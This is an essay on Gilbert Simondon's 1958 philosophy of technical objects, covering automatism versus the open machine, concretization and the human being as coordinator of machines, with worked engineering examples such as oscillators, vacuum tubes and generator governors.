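# Simondon on open machines, automatism and the human coordinator

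## Simondon's 1958 theses and the machines they were about

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher who wrote about machines and about how individual things of any kind come into being. He studied in Paris at the École normale supérieure and the Sorbonne. According to Monoskop's *Gilbert Simondon*, his teachers included Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a philosopher of perception, and Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of science. In 1958 he defended two doctoral theses, as the French system then required. The main thesis, *Individuation in Light of Notions of Form and Information*, is a general theory of how individuals arise, with crystals and termites among its examples. The complementary thesis, *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, is about engines, vacuum tubes and other machinery. Simondon used "technical object" as a general term for tools, machines and installations,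 and he studied them by how they work and how they came to be rather than by what people use them for.

In his thesis on technical objects, Simondon argued that a machine is better the more it can take in from outside, not the less it needs people, a question that is still disputed. In the introduction, which the journal *Laboreal* reprinted in Spanish as Simondon's *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (2018), he described automatism as a rather low degree of technical perfection. Automatism means operation that runs through a predetermined course without taking in outside information, and whoever makes a machine automatic has to sacrifice many of the things it could otherwise have done. The better machine keeps part of its operation open to outside information, and a group of such machines needs a human being among them. Admirers of machines, he thought, usually rank them by their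 automatism and expect it to increase until all machines join into one. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a machine that runs for a month with nobody near it is advanced or rather crude.

### Two theses and their slow reception

In his thesis on individuation, Simondon complained that philosophers start from the finished individual and then look for whatever made it. He wanted to start from the process of individuation instead. He thought many beings go on individuating for as long as they exist, always in relation to their surroundings.

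He approached machines in the same way. In the book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*, he wrote that the petrol engine is the whole succession of engines from the earliest to those still evolving, not any single engine. Naming machines by their use hides this. A spring motor and a steam engine are both called engines, but the spring motor has more in common with a crossbow than with a steam engine.

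Readers disagree about how well the two theses fit together. Raden, in *Review of Gilbert Simondon's On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, reads the book on machines as an application of the theory of individuation, so that one account explains how both organisms and machines come about. The reviewer in *About time*, an article on the English translation of the other thesis, is less convinced, arguing that a machine, like a stone, looks already finished, and that Simondon never explains how finished things belong in a theory of things still in the making. This objection has some force against a single lawnmower but less against the lineage of lawnmowers, which is what Simondon usually had in mind.

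Simondon's book on technical objects came out in 1958. His book on individuation appeared in abridged form in 1964, with a further part in 1989 and a complete French edition only in 2005. According to Monoskop, few people read it until the philosopher Gilles Deleuze reviewed it in 1966. Ninian Mellamphy's unofficial, partial English translation of the book on technical objects had circulated since 1980, but the first complete one, by Cécile Malaspina and John Rogove, appeared in 2017, long after transistors had replaced the vacuum tubes that fill the book. Taylor Adkins's complete translation of the book on individuation followed in 2020. Raden credits part of the revival of interest in Simondon to Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology who built on his work. In 2012 the sociologist Bruno Latour still described the book on technical objects as no less famous than unread, a remark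 that Heßler (2016), in *Gilbert Simondon und die Existenzweise technischer Objekte*, quotes with evident sympathy.

### The machines he took apart

Simondon studied his examples by hand, dismantling machines down to the piston rods and control grids, photographing the parts and arranging the pictures by date. Schmidgen (2012), in *Machine Cinematography*, lists what he photographed: motorcycle engines, from the small Vélosolex to the Norton Manx racer; engines from cars such as the Peugeot 203; ten vacuum tubes made between 1924 and 1952; and two telephones, one from 1928 and one from 1950. The list includes no factory or computer, which matters a little because Simondon's boldest claims are about groups of machines, while his closest observation is of single ones.

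The sequences of photographs show the process Simondon called concretization, in which the parts of a machine come to serve several functions at once. His best-known example is the cooling fin. On early engines, designers added fins to the outside of a plain cylinder and head to get rid of heat. On later air-cooled engines, the same fins also act as ribs that stop the cylinder head from bending under the pressure of the gas. Simondon pointed out that if they were sawn off, the head would lose its shape as well as its cooling. The ribs also help with cooling, because a ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of the same stiffness, and thin metal gives off heat more readily. Simondon called a machine abstract when each part does its one job in isolation, and concrete to the degree that the parts depend on and assist one another. The two functions seldom fit together perfectly, because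 the best position for a fin as a rib may not be the position in which moving air cools it best. Simondon treated the remaining conflict as a residue of abstraction for later designs to reduce.

Simondon could separate technical progress from automatism because this standard doesn't depend on whether the engine runs unattended. He used "technicity" to mean both what makes an object technical and how advanced it is, apart from its price or usefulness. An old engine can therefore be less advanced and still be the better buy. He granted that a 1910 engine withstood overheating better than a 1956 one, and that fishermen got reliable service from old engines taken from scrapped cars.

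Vacuum tubes fit Simondon's argument less well. The triode, an early tube, has a wire grid between a heated electrode and a second one, and the voltage on the grid controls the flow of electrons. Its operation was loose enough that an operator could change the amplification by heating the electrode more or less. Engineers then added more grids, amplification rose from some tens to about 200, and the tube's operation became stricter, until in high-gain tubes this adjustment had more or less disappeared. Simondon counts these changes as progress even though they left less undetermined, yet in the introduction he praises machines for keeping something undetermined. The two claims are compatible if the first is about how the parts fit together inside a machine and the second is about how the machine interacts with what lies outside it. He distinguishes between levels in a way that might support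 this reading.

### Element, individual, ensemble

Simondon describes technical reality at three levels. An element is a component, such as a spark plug or a spring. An individual is a complete machine. An ensemble is a group of machines working together, as in a workshop or a power network. Barthélémy's *Glossary* (2012), whose English translator writes "set" for ensemble, adds that machines in the same hall form an ensemble in the full sense only if they exchange information.

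An individual also needs what Simondon calls an associated milieu, surroundings that its operation both shapes and depends on. Barthélémy gives the example of the Guimbal turbine, a hydroelectric machine with its generator inside the water pipe. The water that drives the turbine also cools the generator, which would overheat outside the pipe, so any explanation of how the machine works has to include the pipe and the water.

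Simondon also treats the levels as historical stages. In his account, eighteenth-century improvement came mostly through elements. Better components did not disturb anyone's habits, and people could believe in steady progress without anxiety. In the nineteenth century, the machine became a technical individual and a rival to humans. When there were only tools, a human being had been the technical individual, carrying the tools and coordinating their actions. A machine that carries its own tools takes over that place. Simondon argued that it can do so only because people had already been filling a machine's role.

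If carrying tools was never the specifically human part of work, a weaver who is replaced by a power loom loses a job, and probably a wage, but nothing essential to being human. This was no comfort at the time, and Simondon did not claim that it was. In Barthélémy's account of Simondon, the displaced worker became an auxiliary who attends the machine, a lower position than that of the old tool-bearer. Simondon hoped that people would instead move to a position above the machines, repairing and overseeing them while the machines carried the tools. Barthélémy notes that this would take a complete reform of how societies divide labour, and he places Simondon among the utopian socialists for it.

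Simondon expected technicity in the twentieth century to reside in ensembles, where exchanging information matters more than capturing energy. He was hopeful about this change because the steam age had made progress look like conquest, whereas he expected networks of machines that regulate one another to stabilize the world around them.

This sequence is schematic as history, and it works better as an account of why attitudes to machines changed than as a way of dating the machines. Barthélémy calls the periods tendencies, and regulated machines existed well before 1900. James Watt's steam engines, for example, had a governor that kept their speed steady. Schmidgen observes that Simondon was not interested in a history of inventors, institutions and interests. Heßler, writing in 2016, found hardly any articles in her own field, the history of technology, that engaged with him.

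### What automation meant in the 1950s

Simondon distinguished automatism from automation, the industrial and economic organisation that uses automatism to replace human work. He held that the significance of automation is economic or social more than technical. A manufacturer may have excellent reasons to automate, such as wages, that are unrelated to how good the machines are.

The word "automation" was still new. Engineers at Ford had brought it into use in the late 1940s for the mechanical handling of parts between machines, and it was most closely associated with the transfer line, a row of machine tools with a conveyor running through it. The conveyor carries an engine block to the first tool, clamps it there, waits until every tool in the row has finished its cut, and then moves all the blocks on by one station without anyone handling them. The simplest lines repeat this cycle whatever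 happens, so if a drill breaks, they keep producing spoiled blocks until somebody notices.

Other machines of the period could correct themselves through feedback, the return of information about a system's output to its input. A household thermostat is a simple example. If it is set to 20 degrees, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, and at 19 degrees it closes an electrical contact that starts the heater. The strip straightens as the room warms, and at 21 degrees the contact opens and the heater stops. Engineers call this feedback negative because the rise in temperature turns off the heater that caused it. Positive feedback pushes a change further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a howl. Simondon wanted every child to learn about self-regulation and positive feedback alongside mathematical theorems.

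The thermostat doesn't fit neatly on either side of Simondon's contrast between automata and open machines. It responds to the room, so it is not a pure automaton, but it responds only to temperature, and in a single way that its maker fixed in advance. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines founded in the 1940s, started from self-correcting devices like this, and much of Simondon's disagreement with it is about how much we can learn from such devices.

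Feedback also controls servomechanisms, powered devices such as power steering that keep moving something until its position matches a command. Simondon accepted them where they were needed, but in *Genesis of the Technical Object* he mocked car makers who fitted them where the driver was strong enough without them and then advertised this as an advance. Some even made a selling point of leaving out the hand crank for starting the engine. Simondon observed that this made the car look simpler but left it more dependent, since there was no other way to start it when the battery was flat. By his standard, more automatism plainly made the car worse, though drivers who had cranked an engine in winter might have disagreed.

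Computers were the newest machines in the discussion. Simondon wrote of calculators that could extract cube roots or translate a short, simple text, and argued that they were not pure automata because their circuits allowed an enormous range of connections. This brief remark is where his argument comes closest to the machines people argue about now.

Heßler describes two opposite pictures in the public debate of the 1950s: people whom machines enslave or make superfluous, and people who command machines at the push of a button. The French critic Jacques Ellul had published a gloomy book on technique in 1954, and the sociologist Georges Friedmann's 1956 study of fragmented work appears in Simondon's short bibliography. Simondon rejected both pictures, which place people outside the machinery as its victims or masters, and instead placed people among the machines. He blamed the confusion on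 a culture that still thought about technology in terms of craft tools. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, he saw the same lag under Soviet collectivism, American capitalism and the planned economies of Western Europe.

The question he raised about engines and calculators now comes up about learning systems. A learning system is a program, such as the language model behind a chatbot, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training procedure has adjusted to data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI agent is a learning system that uses software tools, such as a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input between steps. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person monitors an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. An operator who stands beside a transfer line ready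 to press the stop button exercises oversight, as does a programmer who must approve each change before an AI agent makes it.

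## The argument that the best machines keep a margin of indeterminacy

Simondon's argument for the open machine takes up about two pages of his 1958 introduction. He moves through it quickly and doesn't defend every step. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Making a machine automatic means giving up some of the operations it could have performed and some of the uses people could have found for it.
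2. Automation has an economic or social meaning more than a technical one, so its spread doesn't show that automatic machines are technically better.
3. What does make a machine better is a margin of indeterminacy, a part of its operation that its construction leaves unfixed.
4. Through this margin, information from outside can affect what the machine does.
5. Only machines that are sensitive to information can work together as an ensemble.

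Simondon concluded that a machine of high technicity is an open machine, and that a group of open machines needs a human being as its permanent organiser. The wording of the third step differs slightly between French and Spanish. In the French text, reprinted by Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, the machine's operation contains (*recèle*) a margin of indeterminacy, perhaps out of sight. In the Spanish translation, the operation preserves one. The French is the weaker claim, since a machine can contain a margin that nobody meant to protect.

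### What an automatic machine gives up

A metalworker at an ordinary lathe can turn a screw, a bolt or a chess piece. On an automatic screw lathe of the mid-twentieth century, the cutting tools follow cams, rotating pieces of metal whose outline pushes a lever in and out. The lathe makes thousands of identical screws with nobody touching it, but somebody has to make and fit new cams before it can make a different screw. This loss of versatility is the sort of sacrifice Simondon described, and he added that a machine wholly closed on a predetermined course could give only crude results.

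It is less clear that the sacrifice is unavoidable. In 1952 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that read its movements from punched tape. It ran without anyone working the controls, and changing the tape changed the shape it cut. Simondon could answer that the tape is outside information, so the machine is open. But then the first step is true largely because his definition of automatism excludes outside information. Someone who calls a machine automatic if it can run unattended can accept that step and still want more automatic machines. Much of the disagreement about automatism comes from these two meanings of "automatic".

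Simondon gave the removal of the hand crank from cars as an example of a bad trade. *Technical Mentality*, published posthumously in 2006, explains that a petrol engine at rest cannot start itself. Outside energy must bring it up to a certain speed, beyond which each phase of the cycle prepares the next. A driver can supply that energy by turning a crank, or an electric starter can supply it from the battery. Without the crank, the driver depends on the battery. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, Simondon noted that manufacturers who advertised the crank's removal as progress also made cars that still had one look slightly ridiculous.

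The example is good evidence that commercial motives can pass for technical ones, but it gives weaker support to the rest of the argument. A maker can fit an electric starter and still leave a crank in the boot, so the crank was lost because of a selling decision, not because of the starter. The crank also gives the driver a second source of energy but doesn't let the engine take in information. Without it, the car lost a useful fallback, but not what Simondon elsewhere means by a margin of indeterminacy.

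Simondon needed to separate economic reasons from technical ones because the automated factories of the 1950s looked like evidence against him. If firms were paying for automatic machines, the machines presumably had some advantage. But the two kinds of reason are harder to separate than the introduction suggests. In *Genesis of the Technical Object* he granted that economic and technical pressures converge, since an engine that uses less metal and less fuel is both cheaper and technically better. He thought technical pressures outweighed economic ones in aviation and military equipment, and so regarded these fields as the most active sites of progress. Yet aircraft engineers also wanted automatic pilots, and Simondon himself traced cybernetics to the mathematics of automatic regulators, which he described as particularly useful in aircraft. So even in a field where he thought technical pressures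 dominated, engineers had technical reasons for wanting automatic equipment. He could again reply that an autopilot responds to its instruments and so isn't a pure automaton.

### What a program does to a calculating machine

The calculating machine fits the argument best. For Simondon, its bottom layer consists of automatisms, which are adding circuits and flip-flops that make elementary decisions. A flip-flop is a circuit that stays in one of two states until a pulse moves it to the other. Above these automatisms, the machine has a vast range of ways to switch its circuits. In his account, a program codes the machine's operation by narrowing that range, which restricts its margin of indeterminacy, and the width of the original margin makes it possible for the machine to extract cube roots and do simple translations.

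Suppose a machine has ten switches with two positions each (the numbers here are invented, not Simondon's). It has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible configurations. A program that fixes seven of the switches leaves three free, which allows 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 configurations. A machine that runs off a fixed cam has only one. If outside signals, such as thermometer readings, set the three free switches, the programmed machine can respond to its surroundings in eight ways, while the cam machine can't respond at all.

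The same numbers show that a wider margin isn't always better. With all 1,024 configurations available and nothing to select among them, the machine does no useful work. If the program fixes all ten switches, the machine works, but during that run it is as closed as the cam machine. The only difference is that somebody can load another program afterwards. Most of the useful settings lie between these extremes, and where they lie depends on the job. When Simondon set out the argument, he wrote of "a certain margin", which is about right. A paragraph later he wrote that the greatest perfection coincides with the greatest openness, but his own example doesn't support that, because adding a program improves the machine while making the margin smaller.

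He was more cautious in a note that accompanies his thesis on individuation, which Alombert (2024), in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*, includes among her extracts. There he wrote that all machines are like calculating machines, because their axioms stay fixed for the length of an operation and carrying out the operation doesn't change them. A machine's structure also determines in advance what type of information it can acquire. The three free switches will respond to a thermometer if someone has wired them to a thermometer, and a fire alarm in the same room will make no difference to them. An open machine of this kind really does take in information, but its builder has decided which information that can be. (Learning systems are the obvious case on which to test the claim about fixed axioms.)

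### Where the margin has to lie

Not every kind of indeterminacy improves a machine. If the steering of an old lorry has ten degrees of play, the position of the steering wheel no longer determines the exact position of the front wheels, but this doesn't make the lorry more advanced. A machine wouldn't improve either if one of its parts began to move at random. In Part Two of the book, Simondon dealt with this problem by specifying that the margin must lie at critical moments of the operation, as in a relay.

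A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. A weak current through the coil closes a contact, which lets a much stronger current flow to a motor or a lamp. The strong current is always available, and the relay's construction leaves only the contact's position, open or shut, undetermined until the weak current sets it. Simondon used the relay to distinguish machines from tools. With a hand tool, energy and information come from the same body, as when a sculptor's arms both drive and guide the chisel. A machine has separate inputs for energy and information, and its product results from the information modulating the energy. A series of relays therefore allows a very small signal to control a very large amount of energy.

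A margin of indeterminacy differs from looseness because everything around the unsettled point has to be strict, or the signal gets lost. If the relay had a worn hinge or a weak spring, its contact would sometimes close when no current had arrived and sometimes fail to close when it had. A contact that closed by chance would be no better, since its position would have no connection with the signal. Simondon placed information between pure chance and absolute regularity, an idea that belongs with his criticism of Shannon.

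In the introduction, Simondon briefly mentions an example that helps to explain what a critical moment is. One electronic oscillator keeps another in step by sending it pulses. In one common type of oscillator, a capacitor charges until it reaches a threshold voltage, discharges abruptly and starts again. Suppose the second oscillator takes 1.05 milliseconds per cycle on its own, while the first sends a pulse every millisecond. Each pulse arrives when the capacitor is nearly full and tips it over the threshold slightly early, so the second oscillator keeps time with the first. If the same pulse arrived just after a discharge, it would have no effect, because the voltage would be too far below the threshold. The second oscillator can therefore receive a signal only in the last part of each cycle, and it follows a fixed course for the rest.

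Television sets of the 1950s depended on a margin of indeterminacy. The station sent pulses that kept the set's scanning oscillators in step with the camera. When the picture rolled, the viewer turned a knob marked "hold" to adjust an oscillator's own speed until the pulses brought it back into step. Simondon wrote that even where two machines exchange information directly, a person regulates the margin so that the exchange is as good as possible. The viewer turning the knob is an example. Later sets had no such knob because their circuits made the adjustment automatically.

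The same remedy works for the transfer line that goes on spoiling engine blocks after a drill breaks. An engineer can fit a probe that enters each new hole before the conveyor moves and stops the line if the hole is too shallow. The line then has one moment in each cycle when information about the work can change what happens next, and everything else stays as rigid as before. By Simondon's standard, the line has improved. It has also become more automatic, as a factory manager would say, because nobody has to watch the drills any more.

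Simondon also argued on purely logical grounds that the notion of a perfect automaton is contradictory, in a passage quoted in Barthélémy's (2012) *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*. Such a machine would have no margin of indeterminacy in its operation, yet people expect it to receive, interpret and send out information. If its operation cannot vary, no message can make a difference to it. This is the most rigorous argument in his case, but it applies only to automata that are meant to respond to something. A musical box can lack any margin of indeterminacy without contradiction, because it only has to play its tune.

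### Three meanings of "open"

So far "open" has meant open to information while the machine is running, but Simondon also used the word for a machine's possible connections. Simondon (2017) described the machine as open toward its elements and toward the other machines in an ensemble. He complained that culture treats the machine as a closed block that repeats one motion, which is like reducing a painting to dried and cracked paint on a canvas. An electric motor on a workbench could drive a pump, a lift or a lathe, and its elements could go into other motors. On this view, those possible relations are part of what the motor is, even when it is idle.

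Openness to information and openness to other machines usually go together, because a machine can respond to another's signal only if something in it can change. Machines can also keep in step without any signal, as two looms do when they run off the same shaft. But the shaft in effect makes them one larger machine, and if it jams, both stop. The admirers of automatism whom Simondon describes looked forward to this kind of union. He would not have counted the looms as an ensemble in the full sense, so his claim that only open machines can form an ensemble is partly a matter of definition. The practical point behind it is still reasonable, since machines that adjust to one another can absorb a disturbance that rigidly connected machines would pass on.

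In *Technical Mentality*, openness mainly means that people can repair and extend an object. Simondon called most industrial products closed objects because the buyer accepts or rejects them whole and has no further part in making them. An open object combines parts that are as near to indestructible as possible with replaceable parts that take up the wear, adapt to each use or break first. He gave the example of a fuse. An electric machine only looks simpler without one, and replacing a blown fuse makes the machine as good as before. The owner can also update an open machine by exchanging parts, since industry makes the replaceable ones in identical copies. Simondon found the same quality in a Le Corbusier monastery whose plan already includes the line along which later builders can extend it.

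A machine can be open in one of these senses and not in another. A bicycle is open to repair, but hardly any part of it responds to a signal. A phone with a glued-in battery exchanges information with machines all over the world, but its owner can't open the case. So the reasoning about relays and oscillators, even if sound, gives no reason to make a machine repairable. Simondon had other arguments for repairability, about the waste that follows when people buy cars as they buy clothes. Those arguments concern the distance between making a thing and using it, and they would apply just as well to a machine with no margin of indeterminacy.

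### Is "perfection" a technical fact?

Simondon called automatism a low degree of technical perfection, and he wrote as if anyone could confirm this by looking at machines. Part of the claim can be checked that way. Engineers can measure whether a relay responds to a weak current, how many configurations a circuit allows and whether two oscillators stay in step. These facts support the claim that if you want a machine to respond to circumstances or work with other machines, you have to leave part of its operation open. To rank the open machine higher, you also have to think that responding is better than repeating, which a firm that needs two million identical screws has no reason to think.

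Crevoisier and Widmaier side with Simondon. In their heading for his argument, they describe equating automation with technical progress as an illusion of people who are blind to a machine's sensitivity, its openness to the world. On this description, Simondon's opponent misunderstands machines. But the owner of the screw lathe may understand machines very well and want something else from them.

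Simondon would say that the standard should come from how a machine works, not from what its owner wants. But he drew more than one standard from how machines work. In the note that Alombert includes, he wrote that a machine is more perfect the more its automatism allows it to regulate itself according to its predetermined purpose. This sounds a lot like the view he attacked in the introduction. He then considered a machine that uses the results of earlier stages to adjust its own regulation. He observed that it adapts by reducing its margin of indeterminacy more and more, and becomes ever more closely tied to one particular environment.

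A simple example is a grinding machine that measures each finished part and corrects its own settings. After a week on one kind of steel, it makes hardly any errors, but its settings are wrong for a harder steel. The machine has become better at its task and less ready for any other, so whether it has come closer to perfection depends on whether "perfection" means performance at one task or readiness for others. The two texts are compatible if self-regulation perfects a machine for a given purpose, while the margin of indeterminacy measures its technicity across all the purposes and partners it might have. Simondon didn't make this distinction, and in the introduction he used "perfection" as though there were only one kind.

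*Technical Mentality* is more explicit about the role of values in this argument. Simondon opened it by saying that its subject was axiology, the study of values, and not ontology, the study of what exists. At the end he named openness as the single sign of perfection in a technical mentality, meaning a way of thinking, feeling and choosing. The claim is easier to defend as a proposal about what to value in machines, supported by facts about relays and fuses, than as a finding about machines. It is also less forceful, because an opponent can accept all the facts and weigh them differently.

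### Tighter parts and open machines

Simondon's own account of progress poses a more awkward problem. Concretization makes the parts of a machine depend more closely on one another, and *Genesis of the Technical Object* describes it in almost the opposite terms from the introduction. One example is the tetrode, a vacuum tube with a screen between its control grid and its anode, the electrode that collects the electrons. The screen could act as a shield at any steady voltage, but the tube works well only if that voltage lies between those of the grid and the anode, and it helps if the screen's wires line up with the grid's. Simondon described this progress as reducing the margin of indeterminacy of the screen's voltage and position. He wrote that the less definite structure was still too open and too abstract.

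The diesel engine shows the same tendency. In the petrol engines Simondon described, fuel and air could mix at any moment before they entered the cylinder. In a diesel engine, the fuel has to enter when the piston has compressed the air and is passing the top of its stroke. Simondon considered the diesel more concrete, though he acknowledged that its stricter system leaves the manufacturer less freedom and the user less tolerance. He even considered openness a fault in handmade objects. A made-to-measure object is always open to new possibilities, which he took as a sign that its parts don't yet belong together.

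The best reply, drawn from Simondon's own examples, is that a good designer removes indeterminacy where it does harm and provides it where somebody can use it. In the early Crookes X-ray tube, for example, the voltage broke up atoms of a thin gas to produce electrons and also accelerated the electrons towards a metal target, where they gave off X-rays. But the gas got in the electrons' way, and the tube was unstable and needed frequent adjustment. In the later Coolidge tube, a hot filament supplies the electrons in a deep vacuum and the voltage only accelerates them. Simondon wrote that this replaced a fuzzy, indefinite structure with one that is perfectly clear and quantitatively adjustable. The Coolidge tube leaves less indeterminate but gives the operator more control, because the heating sets the number of electrons and the voltage sets their speed.

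Amplifying tubes developed in a similar way. In a two-electrode tube at a given temperature, only the voltage between the electrodes varies the current. The triode adds a grid that can also vary the current, and *Genesis of the Technical Object* describes this variation as an "individualized, free and defined property". In the pentode, which has three grids, the current no longer depends on the anode's voltage over a wide range, so there is less interference with the control grid. The older method of adjusting a tube by heating has mostly disappeared, because it would badly disrupt a high-gain pentode. If the margin that Simondon praises in the introduction is a defined input like this grid, it does not conflict with making the rest of the tube stricter, because that is how an engineer gets a clean input.

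Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint a passage that bears on openness to other machines. In it, Simondon compares a machine with a greenhouse flower that gardeners have bred to produce petals and no seed. The plant's functions once formed a coherent system, but they have opened into separate functions that only the gardener's care holds together, and the plant can't live outside. A machine develops in the opposite direction as it improves. At first it needs a laboratory or workshop around it. As its internal system closes, it can leave the workshop, and its relations with other objects begin to regulate it. This is plausible, since an engine that needs a mechanic at its side can't be part of many other systems. But Simondon finished by saying that such an object associates with other objects or is sufficient to itself, so internal closure allows a machine to join an ensemble but evidently also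 allows it to work without one.

Barthélémy removes the conflict in another way, by defining the open machine as one that integrates its associated milieu into its operation. His example is the Guimbal turbine, whose generator depends on the surrounding water for cooling. On this definition, concretization can't conflict with openness, because integrating the milieu is part of concretization. But openness then loses its connection with information, because the water would cool the generator just as well if no outside signal could change what the turbine did.

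These replies help little with repair and extension. Simondon did argue in *Technical Mentality* that strictness helps there too. A fuse is replaceable because its manufacturer has fixed the current at which it melts, and he thought that the more rigorous this kind of standardization was, the more perfect the machine. But this strictness applies to the connections between parts, whereas concretization gives several functions to the same part. When the cooling fins are also the ribs that keep a cylinder head in shape, a mechanic can't replace the fins without replacing the head. The generator of the Guimbal turbine can be so small because it sits inside a water pipe, which also makes it harder to reach for repairs. Simondon wrote of a right measure in how closely a machine's lasting parts depend on its replaceable ones, and to find it a designer will sometimes have to accept a less concrete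 machine that people can repair.

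## The human being as coordinator of machines

A machine that leaves part of its operation open needs something to set that part, and when several such machines work together, their settings have to suit one another. Simondon gave this job to a person. In the 1958 introduction, he called the human being the permanent organiser of a society of technical objects, the living interpreter of machines to one another, and the coordinator and inventor of the machines around him. He contrasted this role with that of an overseer watching a troop of slaves. He thought people who fear a revolt of the machines like the idea of an overseer because they believe keeping machines in servitude will prevent one.

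For Simondon, the person who coordinates machines is also an inventor, because invention continues after a machine goes into service. He described machines as human gestures fixed in working structures, and held that these structures need support while they run. Suppose a mechanic finds that a new piston pump causes water hammer in an old pipe, and fits an air vessel between them to smooth the flow. By Simondon's account the mechanic is inventing, even though he designed neither the pump nor the pipe.

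### The conductor and the overseer

Simondon compared the coordinator to an orchestra conductor. The conductor can direct the musicians only because he plays the piece as they do, and just as intensely. He slows them down or hurries them, and they do the same to him. Simondon added that the whole group slows or hurries each of its members through the conductor.

Suppose an oboist takes a longer breath than usual in a slow passage. The conductor hears it and holds back the next beat, which passes the delay on to the rest of the orchestra, including violinists who can see his hand but may hardly hear the oboe. He also has to judge whether to wait, because if a player is merely dragging, it is better to keep the beat and let the player catch up.

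An overseer of slaves needs none of this skill. He has to see whether the work is getting done and deal with anyone who stops, which he can do without knowing how to do the work. The conductor has to know the operation from the inside while it is going on, and he has to let it affect him. This sets a higher standard for the person among the machines. Someone who watches a row of warning lights and presses a stop button when one turns red may oversee the machines well without conducting them.

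Simondon didn't say what it would mean to "play" along with a machine. Presumably the coordinator follows each machine's operation closely enough to know what it will need next. A passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint suggests where this might happen. Simondon writes there that places such as a railway traffic control centre and an airport control tower command respect because they are key points in a network, not because of the equipment inside them. A railway controller does something like what the conductor did for the oboist when holding a local train for four minutes so that passengers from a late express can catch it.

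The comparison with a conductor fits less well when the machines are very fast or very numerous. Nobody can feel the beat of an oscillator running at a thousand cycles a second. *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* describes humans, in Simondon's account, as conductors of a "world-orchestra" of technical artifacts, but nobody could follow every part in an orchestra of that size. The introduction is more modest and refers to the machines around a person.

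### What a person adjusts between two oscillators

Simondon held that a person has work to do even when two machines exchange information directly, as when pulses from a pilot oscillator keep a second oscillator in step. He gave no details of how a person regulates the margin of indeterminacy there, but simple arithmetic shows what there is to regulate.

Suppose again that a second oscillator takes 1.05 milliseconds per cycle on its own, and that its capacitor charges at a steady rate. If each pulse adds a tenth of the threshold voltage, it can trigger the discharge only once the capacitor has reached nine-tenths of that voltage, 0.945 milliseconds into the cycle. The oscillator will therefore keep in step with any pilot whose pulses are between 0.945 and 1.05 milliseconds apart. If the pilot drifts to one pulse every 0.9 milliseconds, the two fall out of step.

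A technician can fix this by amplifying the incoming pulses until each one adds three-tenths of the threshold voltage. The second oscillator will then follow pulses as little as 0.735 milliseconds apart. But the amplifier also strengthens any interference on the line. A stray spike as strong as a pulse, arriving when the capacitor is four-fifths full, will now trigger a discharge at the wrong moment, though it would have had no such effect at the old setting.

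The best setting depends on how far the pilot is likely to drift and how noisy the line is. A single pulse doesn't reveal either, so someone who knows the installation has to find them out. The person in Simondon's example therefore decides how sensitive one machine should be to the other, while the machines exchange messages without him.

### Making machines compatible

In another passage, near the end of the book's 2012 French edition, Simondon wrote that human beings invent technical objects and can solve problems of compatibility between the machines in an ensemble. He denied that they are by nature bearers of tools, a role that would make them the machine's competitors. He used an unusual verb for this work, writing that the human being "compatibilises" machines (*il les compatibilise*) more than he governs them. Crevoisier and Widmaier place the passage first in their selection.

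Simondon had already described such problems inside a single machine. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, he compared the parts of an early engine to people who each work in turn without knowing one another. Designers had to protect these parts from one another's effects by adding what he called "defence structures", such as the first cooling fins. Inside an engine, designers can solve the problem by merging functions in one part, but a pump and a generator have to remain separate machines, so the adjustment has to be made between them.

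Electrical engineers face a problem of this kind when two generators feed the same network, though the example isn't Simondon's. Each generator has a governor, which admits more steam when the machine slows down. A governor that holds the speed exactly constant is ideal for a generator working alone, but two such governors work badly together. If one is set even slightly higher than the other, its generator takes on more and more of the load while the other sheds it. Engineers therefore let each machine slow down a little as its load rises.

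Suppose that two generators can each supply 100 megawatts, and that the first slows by 2 cycles per second between no load and full load, and the second by 4. For every cycle per second that the network slows, the first supplies another 50 megawatts and the second another 25. If demand rises by 15 megawatts, the network slows by 0.2 cycles per second, and the generators supply 10 and 5 megawatts more. They share the extra load with no signal between them except the speed of the network. Letting the machines slow under load makes each governor worse at holding a fixed speed, but it allows the two generators to work together. The engineer chose settings that made this possible without ordering either generator to supply a particular amount, so "compatibilise" describes what he did better than "govern" does.

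### Who is qualified

Simondon then asked who could become properly aware of technical reality and bring that awareness into culture. This question differs slightly from who can run a group of machines, but he did not comment on the shift. He considered three candidates and found them all unsuitable.

Simondon doubted that a worker who works at one machine every day could do it, because repeating the same movements dulls awareness of how the machine is built and works. A later chapter, which Crevoisier and Widmaier also excerpt, adds that work focuses the worker's attention on the material and the shape it has to take, and not on the process that joins them. Simondon thought owners and managers do no better, because they see a machine abstractly, through its price and its results. Reigeluth (2017), in *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon*, explains that for Simondon labour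 understands the elements and capital understands the ensembles. Combining the two wouldn't produce an understanding of the machine itself.

Simondon thought that the pure scientist, who sees the machine as an application of a theoretical law, misses what is specifically technical about it. *Genesis of the Technical Object* gives an example. To stop the fuel in an engine from detonating, engineers needed scientific research on how an explosive wave travels through a mixture of fuel and air at different pressures and temperatures. But the research didn't lead directly to a better engine. That also took experimental work on engines, which Simondon held has a technicity of its own.

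He tentatively settled on the organisation engineer, who lives among the machines and would be something like their sociologist and psychologist. His main reason was that a person who knew only one kind of machine couldn't interpret it to the others. Even a small ensemble contains machines that work on principles from very different sciences, and he thought nearly all machines of his day were mechanical, thermal and electrical at once.

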